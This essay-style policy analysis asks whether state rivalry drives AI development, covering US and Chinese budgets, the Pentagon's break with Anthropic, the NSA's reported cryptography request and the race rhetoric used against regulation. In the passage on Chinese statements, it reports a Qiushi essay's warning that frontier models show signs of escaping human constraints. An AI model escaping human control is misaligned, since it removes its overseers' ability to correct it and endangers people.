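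These patent studies provide little evidence about the latest controls on AI chips. The United States introduced broad restrictions on advanced chips in October 2022, and a patent office often takes two years or more to grant a patent, so most patents granted by 2023 describe work done before the restrictions. Patents are also a poor guide to who leads in the most capable models. IBM and Microsoft held the most American patents in nearly every branch of AI that Fang and colleagues examined, yet IBM is not among the leading frontier AI companies.

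### Links between research papers and surveillance patents

Police contracts show what companies sold to the state, but academics do much of the earlier research. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues examined how computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, contributes to surveillance. According to Nature Asia (2025), they analysed more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents. They found that 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents in a random sample of 100 involved extracting data about people. Some papers obscured this by referring to people as "objects". In an accompanying comment, Jathan Sadowski wrote that the results show close ties between academic research and surveillance by armed forces, police and companies.

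The study is strong evidence that surveillance uses computer-vision research, but weaker evidence that surveillance agencies set the direction of that research. A method for following a person's movements could help a physiotherapist, a games company or a police force. If a surveillance patent later draws on the method, that link doesn't show whether the researcher developed it for other reasons, expected it to be used for surveillance, or chose the topic because police or military sponsors would pay for it.

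Better evidence would come from cases where a sponsor's needs changed and researchers then changed what they worked on. The study of Chinese unrest offers evidence of this kind, since police bought more software after protests and their suppliers then released more products. The Cold War focus on Russian in early machine translation is another useful case. The links between computer vision research and surveillance also involve policing and advertising as well as military uses, so even if demand for surveillance did steer the field, rivalry between states might account for only a small part of that influence.

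*Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats counts of published papers as useful signs of what a country's researchers are interested in and have incentives to study, but notes that they leave out classified research and unpublished work by companies. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are likely to keep their most sensitive projects secret, so the published record may understate how much computer-vision research they fund.

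## Budgets and contracts in 2025 and 2026

The statistical studies mostly cover years before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Budgets, contracts and company accounts show more clearly who pays now, but each measures something different.

### Who pays in the United States

*Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, reports that the money federal agencies had obligated, or legally committed, to AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The contracts' potential value, which agencies would pay only if they used every option, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accounted for 98.9 percent of that potential value.

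The size of the increase depends partly on what counts as an AI contract. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) put obligations at $5.6 billion over three years, about $1.9 billion a year, and found growth of only 6 percent. That annual average is nearly three times the $675 million that Dawson and colleagues give for 2024. Some of the later growth may therefore come from agencies and suppliers describing more of their software as AI.

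Most of this money pays for putting AI to use. Dawson and colleagues found that professional services and information services made up 98 percent of the spending. The largest suppliers included Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and MITRE, none of which is a frontier AI company. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that suppliers sometimes offered AI to agencies that had not asked for it, which fits the pattern of spin-on. It also found that agencies had developed some of their more advanced AI through agreements outside the usual purchasing rules, so a count of ordinary contracts may miss those agreements.

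Companies spend far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together reported roughly $400 billion of capital expenditure for 2025, and early in 2026 they planned to spend more than $600 billion that year. Most of this was for data centres and chips, but some was for other assets, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some was abroad. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) cites a forecast that the world will spend $2.5 trillion on AI in 2026, about 54 percent of it on infrastructure.

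| Sum | Amount | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal non-defence AI research | $3.3 billion | Fiscal year 2025 | Research budgets |
| Federal AI contracts, obligated | $7.2 billion | 2026 | Money committed to suppliers |
| Federal AI contracts, potential | $91.8 billion | 2026 | The most that agencies could pay over the life of the contracts |
| Capital expenditure of four US companies | About $400 billion | 2025 | Data centres, chips and other long-lived assets |
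| World spending on AI | $2.5 trillion | 2026 (forecast) | Infrastructure, services and software |

Adding these sums would count some money twice. If the Pentagon pays Microsoft for AI services and Microsoft spends the money on a data centre, it appears both as a contract and as capital expenditure. The sums also cover different kinds of spending. But even if only a tenth of the four companies' capital expenditure had supported research, that would have been $40 billion, or twelve times the federal budget for non-defence AI research. Including defence research would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

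### Shares of GDP

Historians often compare large projects by their share of gross domestic product (GDP) because the American economy has grown so much. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives peak annual spending as 0.4 percent of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for NASA during the Apollo programme. In mid-2025 those shares were worth about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

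The $7.2 billion of federal AI obligations is about 0.02 percent of US GDP, even counted as a single year's spending. The four companies' capital expenditure in 2025 was about 1.3 percent of GDP. The AI part of that expenditure exceeded Apollo's share of GDP unless nearly 40 percent of the total went to something else. By this measure the US effort is already larger than Apollo, but private companies are paying for most of it and expect to earn the money back.

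Berg and Ho also estimated what a national project could achieve if it pooled the country's AI chips and spent about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. By the end of 2027, it could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. That would be about two years sooner than on existing trends.

The extra speed would come mainly from the state concentrating resources, as it did in the Manhattan Project, rather than from extra money. On existing trends, Berg and Ho expected US spending on AI hardware to average about $230 billion a year anyway, close to Apollo's share. Pooling the chips under one organisation would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five, which would by itself bring progress forward by about a year.

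Berg and Ho's estimate covers computing power, which is only one source of progress in AI. They assume strong political support and a steady supply of chips, which a war over Taiwan could cut off. They also warn that researchers need time for smaller experiments before each large training run, and that more chips may not shorten that work much.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump's order compared to the Manhattan Project, is much smaller than the project Berg and Ho imagined. The mission is meant to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a shared platform of supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific data for work on subjects such as energy, health and national security.

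In July 2026 the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to AI research. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the mission chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, they would spend only about 4 percent of what the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would amount to today.

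It is unclear how much of the $5 billion is new, because an agency can commit money that Congress has already given it for physics or chemistry. Any money redirected from existing programmes would change what scientists work on without raising total research spending. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, who leads the mission at the Department of Energy, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. When the White House announced the $5 billion, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, released a report calling for federal research money to be moved away from universities and towards individual scientists and AI-ready systems. The report makes some diversion plausible but does not show that Gil's office diverted funds.

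The mission mostly helps scientists use AI, so it may affect the direction of American science more than the pace of frontier AI. The department's announcements include an open models initiative, but also a competition to build a quantum computer. Frontier AI companies may benefit by supplying the mission and by using the federal data it opens up.

### What the Pentagon buys

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The full $800 million would be about 0.2 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent on capital projects that year. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models.

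The Air Force paid for SAGE because no company sold anything like it, but military users of AI are now often behind civilian ones. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build AI agents or connect the models to an email account. This is one person's experience, but a customer with worse tools than civilians have is unlikely to be driving the technology's development.

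The administration's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year would greatly increase military spending on AI and autonomous systems. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, of which $46 billion is for a "sovereign AI arsenal" that the Pentagon would build over several years. According to DefenseScoop, officials want to fill newly built data centres with advanced chips and AI supercomputers. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon also requested $54.6 billion for a group that develops drones and other autonomous systems. The group received $225.9 million in 2026.

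Nearly all of this increase depended on a separate bill. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) asked for $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. The request included $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy, which MeriTalk breaks down into $53.6 billion for drones, $46 billion for AI infrastructure and a small remainder. Without the bill, the request for AI and joint command would fall from $58.5 billion to at most $12.5 billion, and the autonomous systems group would get $1 billion.

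*The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reported in July 2026 that leading Republicans on the spending committees doubted such a bill would pass. The war with Iran had also drained the accounts commanders usually use to buy AI software, so AI had to compete with training and maintenance for money. In June, the White House asked Congress for an emergency $87.6 billion but set none of it aside for AI software. Lackey's company sells such software and would benefit from more funding. Still, the article suggests that fighting a war can leave a government with less to spend on AI.

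If Congress provided the full $46 billion and the Pentagon spread it over five years, the Pentagon would spend about $9 billion a year, roughly 1.5 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. That would make it an important customer, but nothing like the near-monopoly buyer the government was for early chips.

Outsiders may find it harder to track the spending in future. Former officials complained that the Pentagon's AI office had removed details of its staff and priorities from its website (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). At the time, the office was turning Maven, the Palantir system that analyses intelligence and helps commanders direct operations, into a permanent programme.

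### The break with Anthropic

A dispute with Anthropic tested how much influence military contracts give the government. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company on 24 February 2026 to accept this demand within three days, and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion.

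In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Officials argued that Anthropic could change the model's behavior and might disable it during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

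The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts reached different results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not forbid its contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, holding that the law applied whatever Anthropic's motives were. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

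The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that some users preferred OpenAI's or xAI's. Michael had written the memorandum that supported the designation, so he had reason to describe the change as a success. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

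Anthropic could afford to refuse. Its agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 0.7 percent of revenue, which the company said in February 2026 was running at $14 billion a year. The wider designation was a greater threat because it could affect sales to military contractors. But Anthropic kept its restrictions, and in December it was still among the companies with the most capable models.

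The government could punish Anthropic and find another supplier, but it could not make the company change its terms. Anthropic could not keep frontier AI out of the armed forces. The Pentagon was able to replace Claude because several companies were competing to offer similar models. The dispute was about how the military may use AI, so it is weak evidence about who decides what the companies research. If Henderson is right, the main effect may be on the next supplier, which could accept the government's terms without a public dispute.

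### The NSA's reported request

The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, attributes this to a New York Times article from early December that relied on unnamed sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause after the companies described unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

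In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had independently discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the encryption used online (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the flaws posed no immediate danger and did not affect the government's new standards for quantum-resistant ciphers. They announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

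The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) interpreted this as a reply to people who want to restrict such research in the United States. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA was disputing accounts of its request.

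The officials could therefore cite foreign rivals as a reason to hold work back, and the companies could cite them as a reason to continue. Rivalry had also given the NSA a reason to slow research in the 1970s, when it worried that public research would give its targets better ciphers. In 2026 its reported fear was that methods of breaking ciphers would reach China.

The evidence that it slowed research is still limited. According to Faisal, The Information reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography. OpenAI may have done this at the government's request or out of its own caution. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If that is correct, the government has more influence over the pace of frontier AI than its contracts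 suggest, and uses some of it to slow companies down.

### China's spending

The Chinese state probably pays for a larger share of its country's AI than the US government does, although the figures are uncertain. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. In 2025 the Chinese government set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). It also announced a venture capital fund meant to bring 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) into AI and other technologies over 20 years. A separate computer chip fund, created in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

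These sums are hard to compare with annual government spending. Spread evenly, the 1 trillion yuan would be about $7 billion a year, shared between several technologies, and it includes money that officials hope to attract from local governments and private investors. The funds also buy shares, which they may later sell at a profit, whereas research grants are not repaid. The $184 billion that Chinese government funds had invested in AI firms by 2023 is also hard to compare because it uses a very broad definition of AI.

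Analysts at Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that AI capital expenditure in China would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, with more than half of it, about $56 billion, coming from the government. This was a forecast, and it is often hard to say whether spending by a state-owned telephone company or a local data centre should count as government spending. Alibaba, a private company, planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years.

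Chinese companies may also invest less than they would like because US controls prevent them from buying the chips they want, so low capital expenditure does not necessarily mean low ambition. The controls have changed. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials were pressing companies to use domestic chips at the time.

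China's latest five-year plan, which its legislature approved in March 2026, gives prominence to "AI Plus", a policy to spread the use of AI widely across industry, science and public services. In 2025 the government set a target of more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. A government might want widespread adoption even without a rival. The plan's goal of independence from foreign technology is a clearer response to rivalry with the United States.

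### Why two successful countries cannot isolate a cause

A Brazilian comparative study attributes the lead of the United States and China in AI to state spending and military integration. Both governments spend heavily on technology, and their armed forces work with AI companies. But both countries also have very large home markets, many engineers and internet companies that were already rich, and these advantages could also explain their lead.

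Comparing the two leaders cannot separate these explanations, because both have all of these advantages. Suppose that ten countries connect their armed forces closely with their technology companies, and only two of them lead in AI. The other eight would show that military integration is not enough for success, but a researcher who looked only at the two leaders would miss this and might conclude that integration caused their success. To find out whether it was necessary, the researcher would also need to look for countries that had done well without it.

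The Soviet Union had strong military demand and intense rivalry, yet it fell behind in computing. Canada helped neural network research survive through civilian grants, with little military involvement, but did not go on to build the largest AI companies. Both countries also differed from the United States in many other ways, so neither comparison settles the question.

The timing is another problem for the claim about the United States. Its companies already led in language models in 2022, when federal AI obligations were only $261 million, according to a count published by Brookings. The large rise in military contracts came later. The armed forces may be buying more AI because American companies are good at it, in which case the lead helped to cause the spending. Decades of public research money came before the lead and probably contributed to it, but much of that money had little to do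 with the Pentagon's present contracts.

The comparison would be more convincing if it showed how state spending produced the lead in each country. Chinese police contracts, for example, gave facial-recognition companies data they could reuse in commercial products. The largest American AI companies have mostly relied on private capital and public text, so "state spending" may describe different things in the two countries.

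### Support outside AI budgets

Spending totals can understate the state's importance, because some of its most useful help costs it little. Berg and Ho calculated that their national project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. The power plants might cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips, but a very large plant normally takes about five years to build. The government could shorten the wait by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put urgent orders first.

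Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over four years. If the chips stand idle for a year because the data centre has no power, the company loses $2.5 billion. A permit that prevented the delay would be worth that much to the company, but the government's budget would show only the cost of processing the application.

State support can also look smaller than it is when it takes the form of land or loans. DefenseScoop reports that the Army has chosen companies to build commercial data centres at two bases, Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground. Because the Army is leasing them the land, its accounts could show this support as income. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital asked for $20 billion to support up to $200 billion of lending. The $20 billion covers what the government expects to lose on the loans, for example through defaults, so the budget shows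 only a tenth of what borrowers could receive. Much of the lending may go to mines and factories rather than AI.

Chip policy costs the US government very little but can affect what American and Chinese companies are able to buy. Export controls keep some advanced chips out of China, which may leave more of them for American customers. The controls also reduce Nvidia's sales, leaving it less money for research, so they could either speed up or slow down American AI development.

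Companies may also invest because they expect government orders later. Lackey reports that investors have put large sums into new defence technology firms, although these firms still receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract spending. Most of them need government contracts to repay their investors, so expected military demand is probably a major reason for their research. Expected military demand matters much less to the largest AI investors. The whole $46 billion that the Pentagon wants for its AI arsenal would cover less than 8 percent of the capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026.

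## What governments, companies and researchers say drives them

Contracts show what a government bought but seldom why. Strategies, speeches, testimony and lobbying letters show who gave a reason, when, and what request it supported, but not whether it caused the decision. In 1983 DARPA's director warned Congress about Japan while privately doubting the threat, and officials and companies may now be citing China in the same way. A stated reason is better evidence of motive when people give it in private or act on it to their own disadvantage.

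### Strategy documents from the United States, China and the EU

Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter examined 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union to see whether governments describe AI as an arms race. The papers they cite date from 2017 to 2021. In a German summary of the study, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter compare the documents with an arms race on four features.

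| Feature | In an arms race | In the strategy papers |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | One side's gain is the other's loss | Governments waver between this view and joint gains from cooperation |
| Actors | States act as single units | States steer networks of companies, universities and agencies |
| Motives | Security | Security, economic growth and status |
| Technology | A weapon | A key technology with many uses |

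Schmid and Reuter conclude that "geopolitical innovation race" describes AI development better than "arms race". Chinese papers occasionally mention AI weapons such as "killer bees", but mostly present AI as a way to transform the economy. The EU is more open to shared gains than the United States, which measures success by its lead over others. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a notice from their research group, PEASEC, adds that governments rarely use their opportunities to cooperate across borders.

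The conclusion depends partly on how strictly one defines an arms race. Under a strict definition, much of Cold War computing would not count as one either, since companies and universities built SAGE, the United States went to the moon largely for prestige, and chips soon had civilian buyers. AI could therefore be an innovation race and still be driven by state rivalry as much as computing was in the 1950s.

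The papers are also old, and Schmid and colleagues note that the American state and industry have become more closely tied since 2025. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, describes federal policy as now asserting state influence over the whole of AI technology, mainly in the name of winning the race with China. If that is right, the older papers understate how prominent rivalry has become in American policy.

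Researchers at the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies such as the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. They found many shared priorities, although talk of a contest between the United States and China had led them to expect incompatible approaches. However, such bodies publish what their members can agree on, so these documents are weak evidence of what the members do on their own.

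### Whether China is racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the core of his argument. He also argued that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, that many of the people who promote them stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

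Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives evidence about China's aims. "AI Plus", China's policy for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan approved in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power. A country short of advanced chips has a particularly good reason to pool them if it wants to reach AGI first, so this is fairly good evidence that China has other priorities, unless it is pooling them in secret.

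*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the two countries as betting on different things, with American investors expecting large gains from frontier models and China making narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products. But China is not clearly ahead in using AI. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 percent of China's working-age population used it, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States. A 2024 survey of organisations had put China ahead, by 83 percent to 65 percent.

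Chinese officials and scientists do speak of competition, though. In 2017 the government set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes President Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI and world order, describes all the major countries as pouring resources into a fierce contest for the same heights. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim therefore holds for the story of a race to AGI that brings lasting dominance, but not for competition in general.

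Chinese leaders use different language when they address other countries. Xi told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI must stay under human control, and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* under the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan (2026) blames "individual countries" for treating AI as a security matter and repeatedly imposing export controls, and also warns that frontier models show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might threaten human survival.

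The essay shows that the party's most authoritative journal now discusses superintelligence, but as a danger rather than a prize. That would not reassure American sceptics such as NIPP, a US defence policy institute, which argues that China knows it is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, and that it gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. On this reading, Chinese appeals for restraint are a competitive move. Xi's speech fits either interpretation, so how China uses its chips and money is a better guide to its motives than what its leaders say abroad.

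American talk of a race could also help create one. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold, much as false beliefs about a missile gap once hurried the United States. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of *America's AI Action Plan*, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

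The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. This description fits the evidence better than a single race or no race at all. It also allows for the possibility that the companies are competing for AGI while the Chinese government mainly wants a stronger economy and independence from American technology.

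### What officials say governed their decisions

Former officials in the Biden administration give the most direct evidence that rivalry mattered. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies. The next month, before ChatGPT's release made AI a major public issue, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan explained that the administration believed China was determined to overtake the United States, and that a large lead in computing power would preserve a lead in AI, particularly for national security.

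Officials said much the same in private. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, January 2025), summarizing background conversations with Biden's senior team, reported that every move had been calculated to stop China from winning and that officials had "basically said" nothing else mattered. These are the reporters' words, although Amadori and colleagues mistakenly attribute them to Sullivan. A summary of anonymous conversations may exaggerate, but the policy matched it. The chip controls cost Nvidia, one of the most valuable American companies, many of its sales in China, and a government would be unlikely to accept that loss for rhetoric alone.

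The evidence on the government's decision to hold China back is good, but it does not explain why American companies were building large language models. Sullivan, the official who did most to treat AI as a contest between states, told Axios that private companies outside government controlled AI development, unlike the development of atomic weapons, space technology and the Internet.

Officials and their critics disagree about where the Biden administration's export controls came from. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, came to the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central to AI and that AI mattered for national security. The ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* credits a small White House team with moving early on the controls, and presents technical understanding as a stronger influence on such policies than lobbying. Transformer points out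 that several of the people behind the controls had worked at CSET, a research centre funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy, which was also an early donor to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder. Buchanan and his colleagues may have known their subject well and still have taken their assumptions from a small circle of people.

Under Trump, the stated goal stayed the same but the policy changed. In June 2025 Axios described the fear of Chinese supremacy in AI as a rare belief that Trump and Biden shared. Trump later let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, which Sullivan says the Biden team would have forbidden. Sullivan thinks Trump sees China mainly in economic terms and gives the technology contest little weight. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, explained the decision differently. He said the United States wins if the world runs on American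 technology, so it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips.

An official who wants to beat China could therefore support either selling chips or banning their sale, and other influences, including what companies want, can decide which policy the official chooses.

### When companies began to invoke China

American technology companies began to use China as an argument soon after the Chinese government published its AI plan in 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in government money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The table, drawn from accounts by Transformer and Abiri, lists some requests that companies have since supported by citing China.

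| Year | Who invoked competition with China or other rivals | For what |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | No break-up of Facebook, and freedom to develop facial recognition |
| 2024 | A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster building of data centres, fewer copyright limits on training data and relief from state AI laws |
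| 2025 | Google | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Fewer barriers to government use of AI, and more government capacity to test powerful models |

OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. A company that feared China might well ask for more data centres, but China's relevance to the copyright proposal is less obvious. Using one threat to support every request suggests that OpenAI chose the argument for its audience, even if its managers also believed it.

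Companies have also used the argument against one another's interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter export controls, arguing that China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia called such controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips abroad and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Amodei's warnings also fit his long-standing concern about the dangers of AI, though.

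Politicians may have learned some of this language from the industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the themes of the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often linked lightly regulated AI with American values and treated hostility between countries as a given, and several senators then made the same link. The speaking order is weak evidence of influence, because the armed forces had been talking to senators about China for years. The historian of war Lawrence Freedman argues more generally, in an anthology from the Bennett School, that domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real geopolitical need can.

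### What researchers and company staff say

Company submissions present the views of managers and lobbyists. Surveys of researchers are a better source on researchers' own motives, but two of the best-known predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest.

In autumn 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers placed little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest, and trusted most Western technology companies somewhat more. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military uses, such as logistics. In 2020 CSET published a survey of 160 AI professionals in American industry. Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and respondents were more willing to work on those with a humanitarian purpose.

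Neither result suggests that AI researchers of the time saw themselves as taking part in a national contest. But the surveys asked mostly about what work respondents approved of, not why they had chosen their own. Whether someone would accept a Pentagon grant doesn't show whether they want the United States to lead China. The field has also changed since 2019, when the Pentagon had no agreements to use frontier language models and many of the people who now build them were still students.

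More recently, about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI. The signatories included chief scientists and company founders. They chose to sign, so their number does not show what share of all staff agree. Their request suggests that they doubt any one company can slow down alone, which fits the models of races between firms. By asking for an international effort, they also implied that foreign developers would have to slow down.

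### How the race argument affects regulation

Abiri examines how officials and companies use competition with China to oppose regulation. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. This belief assumes that a lead in AI will last, that rules significantly slow development, and that being first adds more security than hurried development removes.

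Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Abiri disputes the first by citing a public ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. These figures may exaggerate how quickly China caught up, because a follower can match the leader on a test the leader has nearly mastered while the leader moves ahead on harder work. Abiri's case against the second assumption relies partly on studies of environmental regulation, which may not apply to AI.

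Rivalry can cause deregulation even if deregulation doesn't make a country safer, because officials can act on mistaken assumptions. Abiri has good evidence that people cite international competition when they argue against AI rules. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the White House said the order's requirements threatened American technological leadership. But Abiri does not measure how much regulation there would have been without China. That same month Trump told agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, including in industries where China was hardly an issue. Since he was cutting rules in general, he would probably have revoked Biden's AI order even without competition from China.

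The argument has also failed when companies pressed it hard. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A technology lobbyist quoted in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, said the country was in a race with China and separate state laws would "only slow us down". Advertisements for the ban warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. California's governor did veto the 2024 bill on safety tests, as its opponents had asked, but his main stated reason was that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses.

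China offers a partial parallel. In April 2023 its regulators proposed strict rules for generative AI. In July they dropped a general licensing requirement and a demand that all model output be true, but kept security assessments and political controls on content. Some scholars think the government wanted to give Chinese companies an advantage over foreign ones, though it might have made the same changes simply for economic growth. As Abiri notes, officials in Beijing deliberate in private, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from published texts.

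Rivalry does not always lead to looser rules, either. Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The NSA reportedly went further, asking for a pause in cryptography research because officials feared that China could steal the results.

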